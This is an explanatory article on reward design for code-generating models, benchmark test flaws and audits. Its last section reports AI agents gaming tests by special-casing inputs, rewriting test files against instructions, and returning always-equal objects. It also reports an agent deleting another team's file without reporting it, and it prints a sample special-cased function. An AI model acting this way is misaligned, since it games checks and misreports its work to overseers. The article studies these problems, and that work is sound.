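Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% had at least three distinct values, so the problem was not a lack of variation in the scores. Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which every attempt had failed, obtained a correct program for each, and measured whether one small update from the failed attempts made that program more probable. Overall, the update barely raised its probability, because some attempts pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away.

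One of their examples asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied all the entries into one enormous number and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass-rate reward reinforced the first program and discouraged the second, even though the second needed only a small fix. According to another language model's assessment, 57.4% of the 392 tasks had this kind of conflict, in which an attempt on the wrong track received a positive advantage and an attempt close to a solution received a negative one.

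Credit for the stages before passing a test is even easier to earn. Sijwali and Saha gave 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and 0.6 + 0.4·*k*/*K* for passing *k* of *K* tests. Under that scale, a program that only prints "0" earns 0.6 on any problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua and found that even a reward of 0.2 for a wrong program that ran without an error lowered the final scores. The model learned to call its answer a "draft" and print a fixed string such as "0".

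### Tests compared with cheaper rewards

Running tests also takes time. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, a study from May 2026, compared five rewards:

- **Format** is 1 if the software can extract any code from the model's answer.
- **Syntax** is 1 if the code parses.
- **Similarity** compares the code's words and structure with a reference solution.
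- **Static check** is the score from Pylint, a Python tool that looks for likely errors and poor style, divided by ten.
- **Execution** is the share of tests that the program passes, so this study also used partial credit.

They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes. Averaged over the five benchmarks in the study, the share of problems solved changed by these numbers of percentage points:

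| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Syntax | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static check | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Execution | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to execution, since it did better on three of the four models. It also made training faster for two of them. Training with static checks took about as long as training with simple format and syntax rewards, while training with execution took 2.06 times as long for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.93 times as long for Seed-Coder. The choice of reward made little difference to training time for the diffusion models.

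The evidence for static checks is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder scored 85.4% with the static check and 84.8% with execution, a difference of one problem. Each figure comes from a single training run, and another experiment suggests how noisy such scores can be. When Qwen2.5-Coder trained on easy problems, the format reward alone raised its HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, the same score it reached with the execution reward on hard problems. A reward for producing extractable code probably doesn't teach as much programming as a reward for passing tests. The large losses are more convincing, such as DiffuCoder's fall from 65.2% to 49.4% on HumanEval under the syntax reward.

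Combining the format and execution rewards lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score to 47.6%. Introducing four rewards in stages, from format to execution, brought it back to 64.6%, still slightly below its starting score. Qwen2.5-Coder reached 90.9% with all five rewards at once, slightly less than the 91.5% it reached with the execution reward alone.

### Making tasks from repository history

Short programming problems usually come with tests, but most professional programming consists of changing large existing projects. AI developers take such tasks from repositories, which store a project's code and the history of its changes. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, often in response to an issue (a bug report or feature request). If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the project.

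A merged fix contains most of what a training task needs. Suppose a programmer repaired `largest` by starting `best` at the first element and added a test that expects -2 for [-5, -2]. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) selects pull requests that add or modify tests and splits each into a solution patch and a test patch. The task builder restores the code from before the fix and runs the tests, then applies the fix and runs them again. The test on [-5, -2] fails before the fix and passes after it, so it is a fail-to-pass test. An older test on [3, 1, 2] passes both times, so it becomes a pass-to-pass test, which checks that a solution doesn't break what already works. The model gets the issue and the old code, and its solution must pass both kinds of test.

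*SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a change only if it makes more tests pass and breaks none, and reports that only a small fraction of real changes yield useful tasks. A builder must also check that the right tests ran. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a check that looks only at whether the test command finished successfully can accept a setup that never runs them. KAT-Coder's developers also delete the repository's later history, where the model could otherwise look up the fix.

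Working environments in which to run the tests are scarce. Old code needs the right version of the language and of every library it uses. Environment builders usually package these in a Docker image, a file from which a computer can start the same isolated system each time. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used an automatic procedure that chose a Python version by the year of the code change, installed the listed libraries, and tried to resolve missing ones. It succeeded for 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) provided 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories with working environments, and another 64,689 issues without environments.

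Collections have since become much larger, mainly because AI agents now build the environments. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 807,693. According to *Change2Task* (2026), the *daVinci-Env* (2026) collection has 45,320 environments from more than 12,800 repositories. *daVinci-Env* puts their cost at about $891,000, or $19.66 each, nearly all of it for GPU time. Running a model on the tasks to select those of suitable difficulty cost another $576,000. At $19.66 per environment, a collection as large as SWE-Universe would cost about $16 million. Liang and colleagues save money by reusing one environment for changes made to a repository around the same time.

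Developers also create tasks that have no counterpart in the history. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes adding synthetic bugs to real projects. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents invented requests and wrote the tests for them. Its developers then reviewed the tasks for tests that covered too little, which would cause false accepts, or were too strict, which would cause false rejects. A vague description can also cause false rejects, because the model cannot guess which behaviour the tests check for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewriting such descriptions where possible and excluding tasks with defects that couldn't be fixed.

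### From CodeRL to current practice

CodeRL (2022), as Masud and colleagues describe it, trained a model on test results, using graded penalties for different failures and a learned critic. RLEF (2024) extended this to several rounds, in which the model revised its program after seeing how it had run. Both dealt with short, self-contained problems, for which tests take little compute to run.

In early 2025, environments for running whole repositories were still scarce, and *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without running code. The reward was −1 for an answer in the wrong format and otherwise a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the model's patch matched the developer's. This required no environment, so the training could draw on about 11 million pull requests. A model rewarded only for exact matches barely learned, because it almost never reproduced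 a patch exactly. With the graded reward, a model based on Llama 3.3 70B solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, which was the best result for a model of its size at the time.

But text similarity is a poor guide to behaviour. If the developer repaired `largest` with `best = xs[0]`, the wrong patch `best = -xs[0]` would resemble that repair more closely than a correct patch that replaced the whole body with `return max(xs)`. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. Later in 2025, the developers of the DeepSWE agent used verified task completion as the only reward, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 environments in parallel, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

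These scores are now history. By February 2026, SWE-Universe's developers reported 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified for a model trained with its tasks. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by the company's experts. For tasks in repositories, their reward combined partial credit with a strict condition:

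R = (share of fail-to-pass tests passed) if every pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise

A solution that meets 3 of 12 new requirements scores 0.25, and one that meets all 12 but breaks a single old test scores 0. Without this penalty, an agent could raise its score by breaking existing features to complete new ones. The agent never saw the tests for the new behaviour, so it could not write code just to fit them.

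After training, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which contains harder repository issues, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, it rose from one task in 20 to five in 20. The pooled gains on benchmarks released after the training data was collected were statistically significant.

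This success doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results for pass-rate rewards. In the short problems, the tests mostly run one function on different inputs, and a bad method can pass many of them. In Surge AI's tasks, each check corresponds to a stated requirement, so the share of checks passed is probably a better measure of progress. But there was only one training run and no comparison with an all-or-nothing reward, so the success may be due mostly to the tasks themselves rather than the reward.

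### Do the gains carry over to tasks without a check?

Gains often extend to code the model did not train on. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning added 8.3 percentage points on issues the model had seen in training and 7.8 on repositories excluded from training, so the model had learned more than how to fix specific issues.

Training on software issues with SWE-RL also raised Llama 3.3's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 63.2% to 73.7%. Most of this gain came from writing answers in the required format, since the score rose only from 70.9% to 73.7% when answers were graded more leniently on format. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only slightly, from 86.5% to 86.8%.

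*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. Those trained only on code improved by an average of 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. But models trained on code, mathematics or both fell by 0.3 points on a group of benchmarks that included medical, legal and financial questions. Because these models differed in many other ways, Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 code problems. It improved at code but got significantly worse on that group of benchmarks, even though their questions have answer keys and a computer could score them automatically.

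The closest evidence for open-ended conversation comes from training on mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 mathematics problems with an automatic check. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges which of two answers to an open-ended request is better, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. The same amount of training on chat requests, scored by a model of human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. A model trained with an automatic check on 46 times as many questions, from several subjects, reached only 30.3%.

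None of these experiments trained a model on code alone and then measured its open-ended writing or advice, so the size of that effect is unknown. The mathematics results suggest that such training helps a model that has had little other training, but much less than rewarding good answers directly. A developer can also combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on half mathematics, scored by an automatic check, and half chat, scored by the preference model. It matched the mathematics-only model on most mathematics benchmarks and won 46.5% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

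## How often do test suites misjudge a program?

A pass rate counts every program that the tests accept, right or wrong. To find the wrong verdicts, people or agents they supervise have to read the tasks, tests and programs one by one. In 2026 OpenAI did this for the two best-known benchmarks built from GitHub issues, and the nonprofit evaluator METR asked the maintainers of three projects to review AI-written code that had passed the tests. Both found many errors, which were mostly correct programs rejected by the tests in OpenAI's review and code that should not have passed in METR's.

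### Correct solutions that fail

SWE-bench Verified received more human checking than most benchmarks. The original SWE-bench of 2023 took resolved issues from 12 Python repositories, along with the tests that came with each fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 were still flawed. They examined 40 issues that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. If that rate held for all the unsolved issues, about 6% of the benchmark was flawed. The 10% figure assumes that the same rate also held for issues that only one or two of the agents had solved.

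That estimate was too low. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation that the task did not call for. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

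One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can require a particular implementation. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagrams of a program's classes to take type annotations into account. The programmer who originally fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A solution with the same logic in a function called `read_annotation` would fail with an import error before any test checked its behavior.

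One task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has tests that check more than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task is to fix a bug where the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. But the programmer who fixed this bug resolved two other issues in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

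OpenAI audited only 27.6% of the benchmark, so the 82 flawed tasks it found, about 16% of all 500, are a minimum. The other 362 tasks are less likely to have tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 passed them consistently. They could still have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of tasks that a model fails would not find. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so a better model would have had at most 2.7 percentage points left to gain.

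### Answers in the training data

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that fail without a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from text about Django in its training data.

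OpenAI then looked for leaked answers more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each task, and had it question three other models over 15 turns about what they remembered. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change along with the programmer's comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from only its identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the share of tasks that each model had memorized is unknown.

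Leaked answers make the score a poor guide to how the model would do on a new bug. They don't make the tests wrong about the program, since a memorized fix does fix the bug. The score is especially misleading when the tests are also too strict. On the Pylint task, for example, a model that remembers `get_annotation` can pass, whereas one that works out its own solution will probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

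### What does an 80% pass rate mean if 30% of the tasks are broken?

SWE-Bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public set, which has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Leading models went from passing 23.3% of them to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too, and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of it.

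An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour and tests that covered too little of the requested feature.

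A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. A model could pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, reproducing a memorized answer, or writing an incomplete fix that the tests didn't catch. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

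By the same arithmetic, a score of 80.3% is compatible with a pass rate anywhere from 70% to 100% on the sound tasks. The rate is 70% if the model passed all 249 broken tasks and 338 of the 482 sound ones, and 100% if it passed every sound task. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because all the models face the same faulty tests, but a gap of a few points could still come from luck or memorization on the broken tasks.

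The share of tasks with overly lenient tests is particularly uncertain. OpenAI's engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong published the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reports that lenient tests were among the most common faults in 100 randomly chosen tasks that its author audited with Claude's help. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation but no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a program that still required one could pass.

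Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI chose tasks to review. It flagged tasks using records of failed attempts, and a test that almost any program can pass produces few failures. Neither of its reviews covered unflagged tasks, so they probably missed some lenient tests.

The LessWrong post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". Since 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], the operator should return "true", but the test expects "false". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark still uses the old test, so it rejects a correct solution and accepts one that repeats the mistake.

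### Would the maintainers accept code that passes?

In a March 2026 study, METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written changes as if programmers had submitted them. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They could accept it or request revisions, and they gave a reason for each rejection.

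Maintainers can disagree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward.

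Those two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' attempts on average, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment depends heavily on only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap appeared in all three projects but was much larger for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18 points).

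A rejected change may still be a correct program. Some rejected code failed to resolve the issue or broke something else, so its passing test result was a false accept. Other code was rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests aren't meant to check. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still about half the automatic ones.

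METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and none of the models is recent. METR found some signs that acceptance had risen more slowly than test scores, but it considered this evidence weak, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

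### How much a pass is worth

The value of a passing result depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts that are right, *s* the share of right programs that pass the tests, and *f* the share of wrong programs that pass. The probability that a passing program is right is then:

P(right | pass) = *s·p* / (*s·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

The probability that a passing program is correct is the share of all attempts that are correct and pass, divided by the share that pass for any reason. Suppose a suite passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, the probability is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.1), or 83%. If only a tenth are correct, it is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18), or 35%, so nearly two out of three passing programs are wrong.

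A false accept rate of 20% is not extreme. METR's adjusted figures imply that the tests passed about 36% of the changes that maintainers would have turned down. This estimate counts a change as right if a maintainer would accept it, and assumes that the tests never reject an acceptable change.

The matching formula for a failing program helps to explain how false rejects become more prominent as models improve:

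P(right | fail) = (1 − *s*)·*p* / ((1 − *s*)·*p* + (1 − *f*)·(1 − *p*))

With the same suite, if a tenth of the model's attempts are correct, fewer than 1% of failing programs are correct. That share rises to 36% if nine-tenths of the attempts are correct. The suite's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the model writes so few incorrect programs that correct programs failed by mistake make up a large part of the failures.

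The errors also distort comparisons between models. The expected pass rate is *s·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*), so a model that is right half of the time would score 57.5% on this suite, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 87.5%. This shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 30. Taking more samples doesn't correct this, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result each time.

The audits appear to conflict on how often tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, and most of those flaws could make a correct solution fail. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found wrongly rejected changes for only one issue, and METR concluded that false rejects were rare enough to ignore in its main analysis.

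But the two figures measure different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, where faulty tests are easiest to find, and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether a particular failed change was good enough to accept. If a model misunderstood the Pylint issue and also left out `get_annotation`, OpenAI would count the task as flawed, while METR would count the rejection as correct. METR's maintainers were also demanding, rejecting about a third of the human fixes. METR did not choose its 31 changes at random, and even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

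### How to measure and strengthen a test suite

Developers can often find weak tests without waiting for a wrong program to pass. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is the simplest measure. Take a repaired version of the function `largest`, which starts `best` at the first element of the list:

```python
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
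            best = x
    return best
```

The test [3, 1, 2] never runs the line `best = x`, because no element is larger than the first. A coverage tool would report this, and the developer could add [1, 3, 2], which runs every line. But coverage records only which code ran, and a test can run a line without checking its result. The NodeBB tests may well have run most of the registration code, but none of them tested registration without an email address.

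Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a working program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. It then reports the share of copies that failed at least one test. The table shows five changes to the repaired `largest` and the tests that would detect them.

| Planted change | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 3, 2] | [-5, -2] |
|---|---|---|---|
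| start `best` at 0 | missed | missed | caught |
| use `<` instead of `>` | caught | caught | caught |
| return the last element | caught | caught | missed |
| return the first element | missed | caught | caught |
| use `>=` instead of `>` | missed | missed | missed |

The test [1, 3, 2] covers every line but misses the first change, which is the original bug. A developer who saw that this copy had survived would know to add a test with a list of negative numbers. No test can catch the last change, because replacing `best` with an equal number has no effect on the result. Programmers call such a copy an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. No tool can identify all equivalent mutants, by Rice's theorem, so somebody may have to inspect the copies that survive. Mutation testing is also slow for large projects, since it may run the whole suite once for every planted fault.

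Another way to strengthen a suite is to add inputs. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave the HumanEval problems about 80 times as many tests. They asked ChatGPT for interesting inputs, generated many more by altering those automatically, and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its apparently correct programs was wrong. The new inputs also exposed mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

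Adding test inputs reduces false accepts but cannot fix a test that is too strict. It can even make the suite reject more correct programs if the expected outputs include arbitrary choices in the reference solution, such as what `largest` does with an empty list. Brand and Denain point out that new tests that only the original fix can pass would make a task harder or impossible.

### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge the code

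The coding company Cognition has tried to reduce both kinds of error with its FrontierCode benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and decided what they would require before merging a change. Each task has weighted criteria, some of which are blockers that a maintainer would insist on. A solution that misses any blocker scores 0. A solution that meets every blocker gets the combined weight of all the criteria it satisfies, so code that works but is hard to read loses some credit.

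Ordinary tests check behaviour where possible. If a valid solution uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to match, which would prevent the false reject in the Pylint example. Other checks limit how many files and lines the agent may change, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. The agent's own tests must fail on the unfixed code. This requirement works like mutation testing with the real bug as the only fault, and it rules out tests that pass whatever the program does.

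Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Lu and colleagues say this process led to 81% fewer errors, but they describe that figure in one place as the reduction in false accepts compared with SWE-Bench Pro and in another as the reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks". The size of the improvement is therefore unclear, and the figure comes from Cognition's assessment of its own product.

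Some of the criteria are debatable. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The result on screen is the same, so a purely behavioural test would pass this solution. The maintainer would not merge it, because a blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function. Otherwise, a later change to that function might affect only the first line.

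Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more repositories and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. OpenAI counts unstated requirements as a flaw in a task unless a competent programmer could reasonably infer them. FrontierCode relies on that exception, so the fairness of its scores depends on how well its maintainers judge what someone new to the project could infer. Cognition did not assume that existing fixes were correct, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the one that the project had merged.

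The harder version separates models more clearly. On version 1.1, the eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6% and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 49.1% in Anthropic's own comparison of November 9, as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, but it ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at one of its highest. More effort does not always raise the score, since Fable did worse at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

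A solution that clears every blocker can still lose credit for quality, so the share of solutions that clear them all is at least as high as the 49.1% score, and probably higher. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that the answers don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as they audited SWE-Bench Pro. Maintainers also spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is feasible for a benchmark of 150 tasks like the first version. At that rate, a training collection the size of SWE-Universe would take over 32 million hours, so developers still build most training tasks automatically.

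## What do models learn when tests can be passed without doing the task?

A wrong program can pass its tests by accident, or because the model wrote code to fit the tests. The version of `largest` that starts `best` at 0 passes the test [3, 1, 2] by accident, since the author of the test didn't think of lists with only negative numbers. Suppose the developer then adds the test [-5, -2], and the model responds with two extra lines:

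```python
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    if xs == [-5, -2]:
        return -2
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

This function passes both tests but still returns 0 for [-4, -1]. The new lines make the test pass without helping to find the largest element. Researchers call this gaming the tests, or reward hacking.

When a model games its tests, a passing result is weaker evidence that a program is correct. The estimates in the previous section used a fixed share of wrong programs that pass, but a model that learns to write code for the tests will raise that share. In the example where half of all attempts were correct, 83% of the passing programs were correct. If gaming raised the share of wrong programs that pass the same tests from 20% to 60%, that figure would fall to 61%.

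In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) say an agent has gamed a test when the fault that the test missed is also what raised the score. One of their examples is a program that runs several operations at once and uses locks to stop them from interfering with each other. If the code has a timing bug that the tests happen to miss, that is an ordinary false accept. An agent trying to make the program faster might instead remove the locks, which games the tests if they never run the workload that would expose the resulting bug. This definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

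### Special cases, altered tests and missing requirements

The extra lines in `largest` are an example of special-casing, in which the program recognises a test input and returns the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found models rewriting the test files, sometimes against explicit instructions. Other models left the files alone and wrote programs that returned an object defined as equal to anything, instead of a number, so every check of the form "is the result 3?" succeeded. Some programs counted how often a test had called them, which let them return different answers for the same input.

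An agent can also drop a requirement that nobody wrote down. Krentsel and colleagues at UC Berkeley describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark filled the database with values that followed a predictable pattern. The agent's version kept only a seed, the starting point for generating the values, and recomputed each value when it was needed. It passed every correctness test and handled about six times as many requests per second, but it no longer stored the data. The case comes from *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, an earlier 2026 paper by some of the same researchers.

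This shortcut was possible partly because the written requirements did not include a rule that a database must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues admit that this had not occurred to them either. The benchmark also used values that a program could reconstruct, unlike most real data. Random values would have prevented the shortcut, because a program can return them later only if it has stored them, but they would not have made up for other missing requirements, such as keeping the data after a crash.

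A human engineer would probably have rejected the design whatever its score, since everyone in the field assumes that databases store data. Agents have read about databases too, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that developers cannot count on them to apply this knowledge when the requirements don't state it. Agents also try many more versions than a person would, and they learn more about what scores well from each test result.

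### How often do models game their tests?

Counting cases is difficult because somebody has to decide whether each passing program did the task. The US standards agency NIST and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) use AI tools to search records of past evaluations for cheating. NIST had people confirm every case it reported. Both warn that their tools may miss cases, so UK AISI describes its figures as lower bounds.

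ImpossibleBench avoids the problem by using tasks that no program can pass while following the written description. Zhong and colleagues took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the descriptions. For `largest`, a "one-off" change would change the expected output for [3, 1, 2] from 3 to 4. A "conflicting" change would keep the original test and add another that expects 4. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any task where either the original fix or the unchanged program passed the altered tests.

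The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the description, point out any faulty tests, and leave the test files alone, so any pass was a violation. On tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

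These rates come from tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They don't measure how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could complete honestly, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often current models cheat on ordinary tasks. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios are set in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared build cache, which holds files that programmers reuse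 when they compile software. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Small gaps between models mean little. If Gray Swan ran each model a few hundred times, the difference between 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% would be a run or two. The large gaps suggest that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of building capable agents, since some of the most capable models cheat least.

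ImpossibleBench and the tracker measure different things, so the low rates at the top do not show that gaming has fallen from 76% to 0.8% since 2025. Deleting another team's file, for instance, has little to do with passing a test suite. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot easily judge what it counted as cheating.

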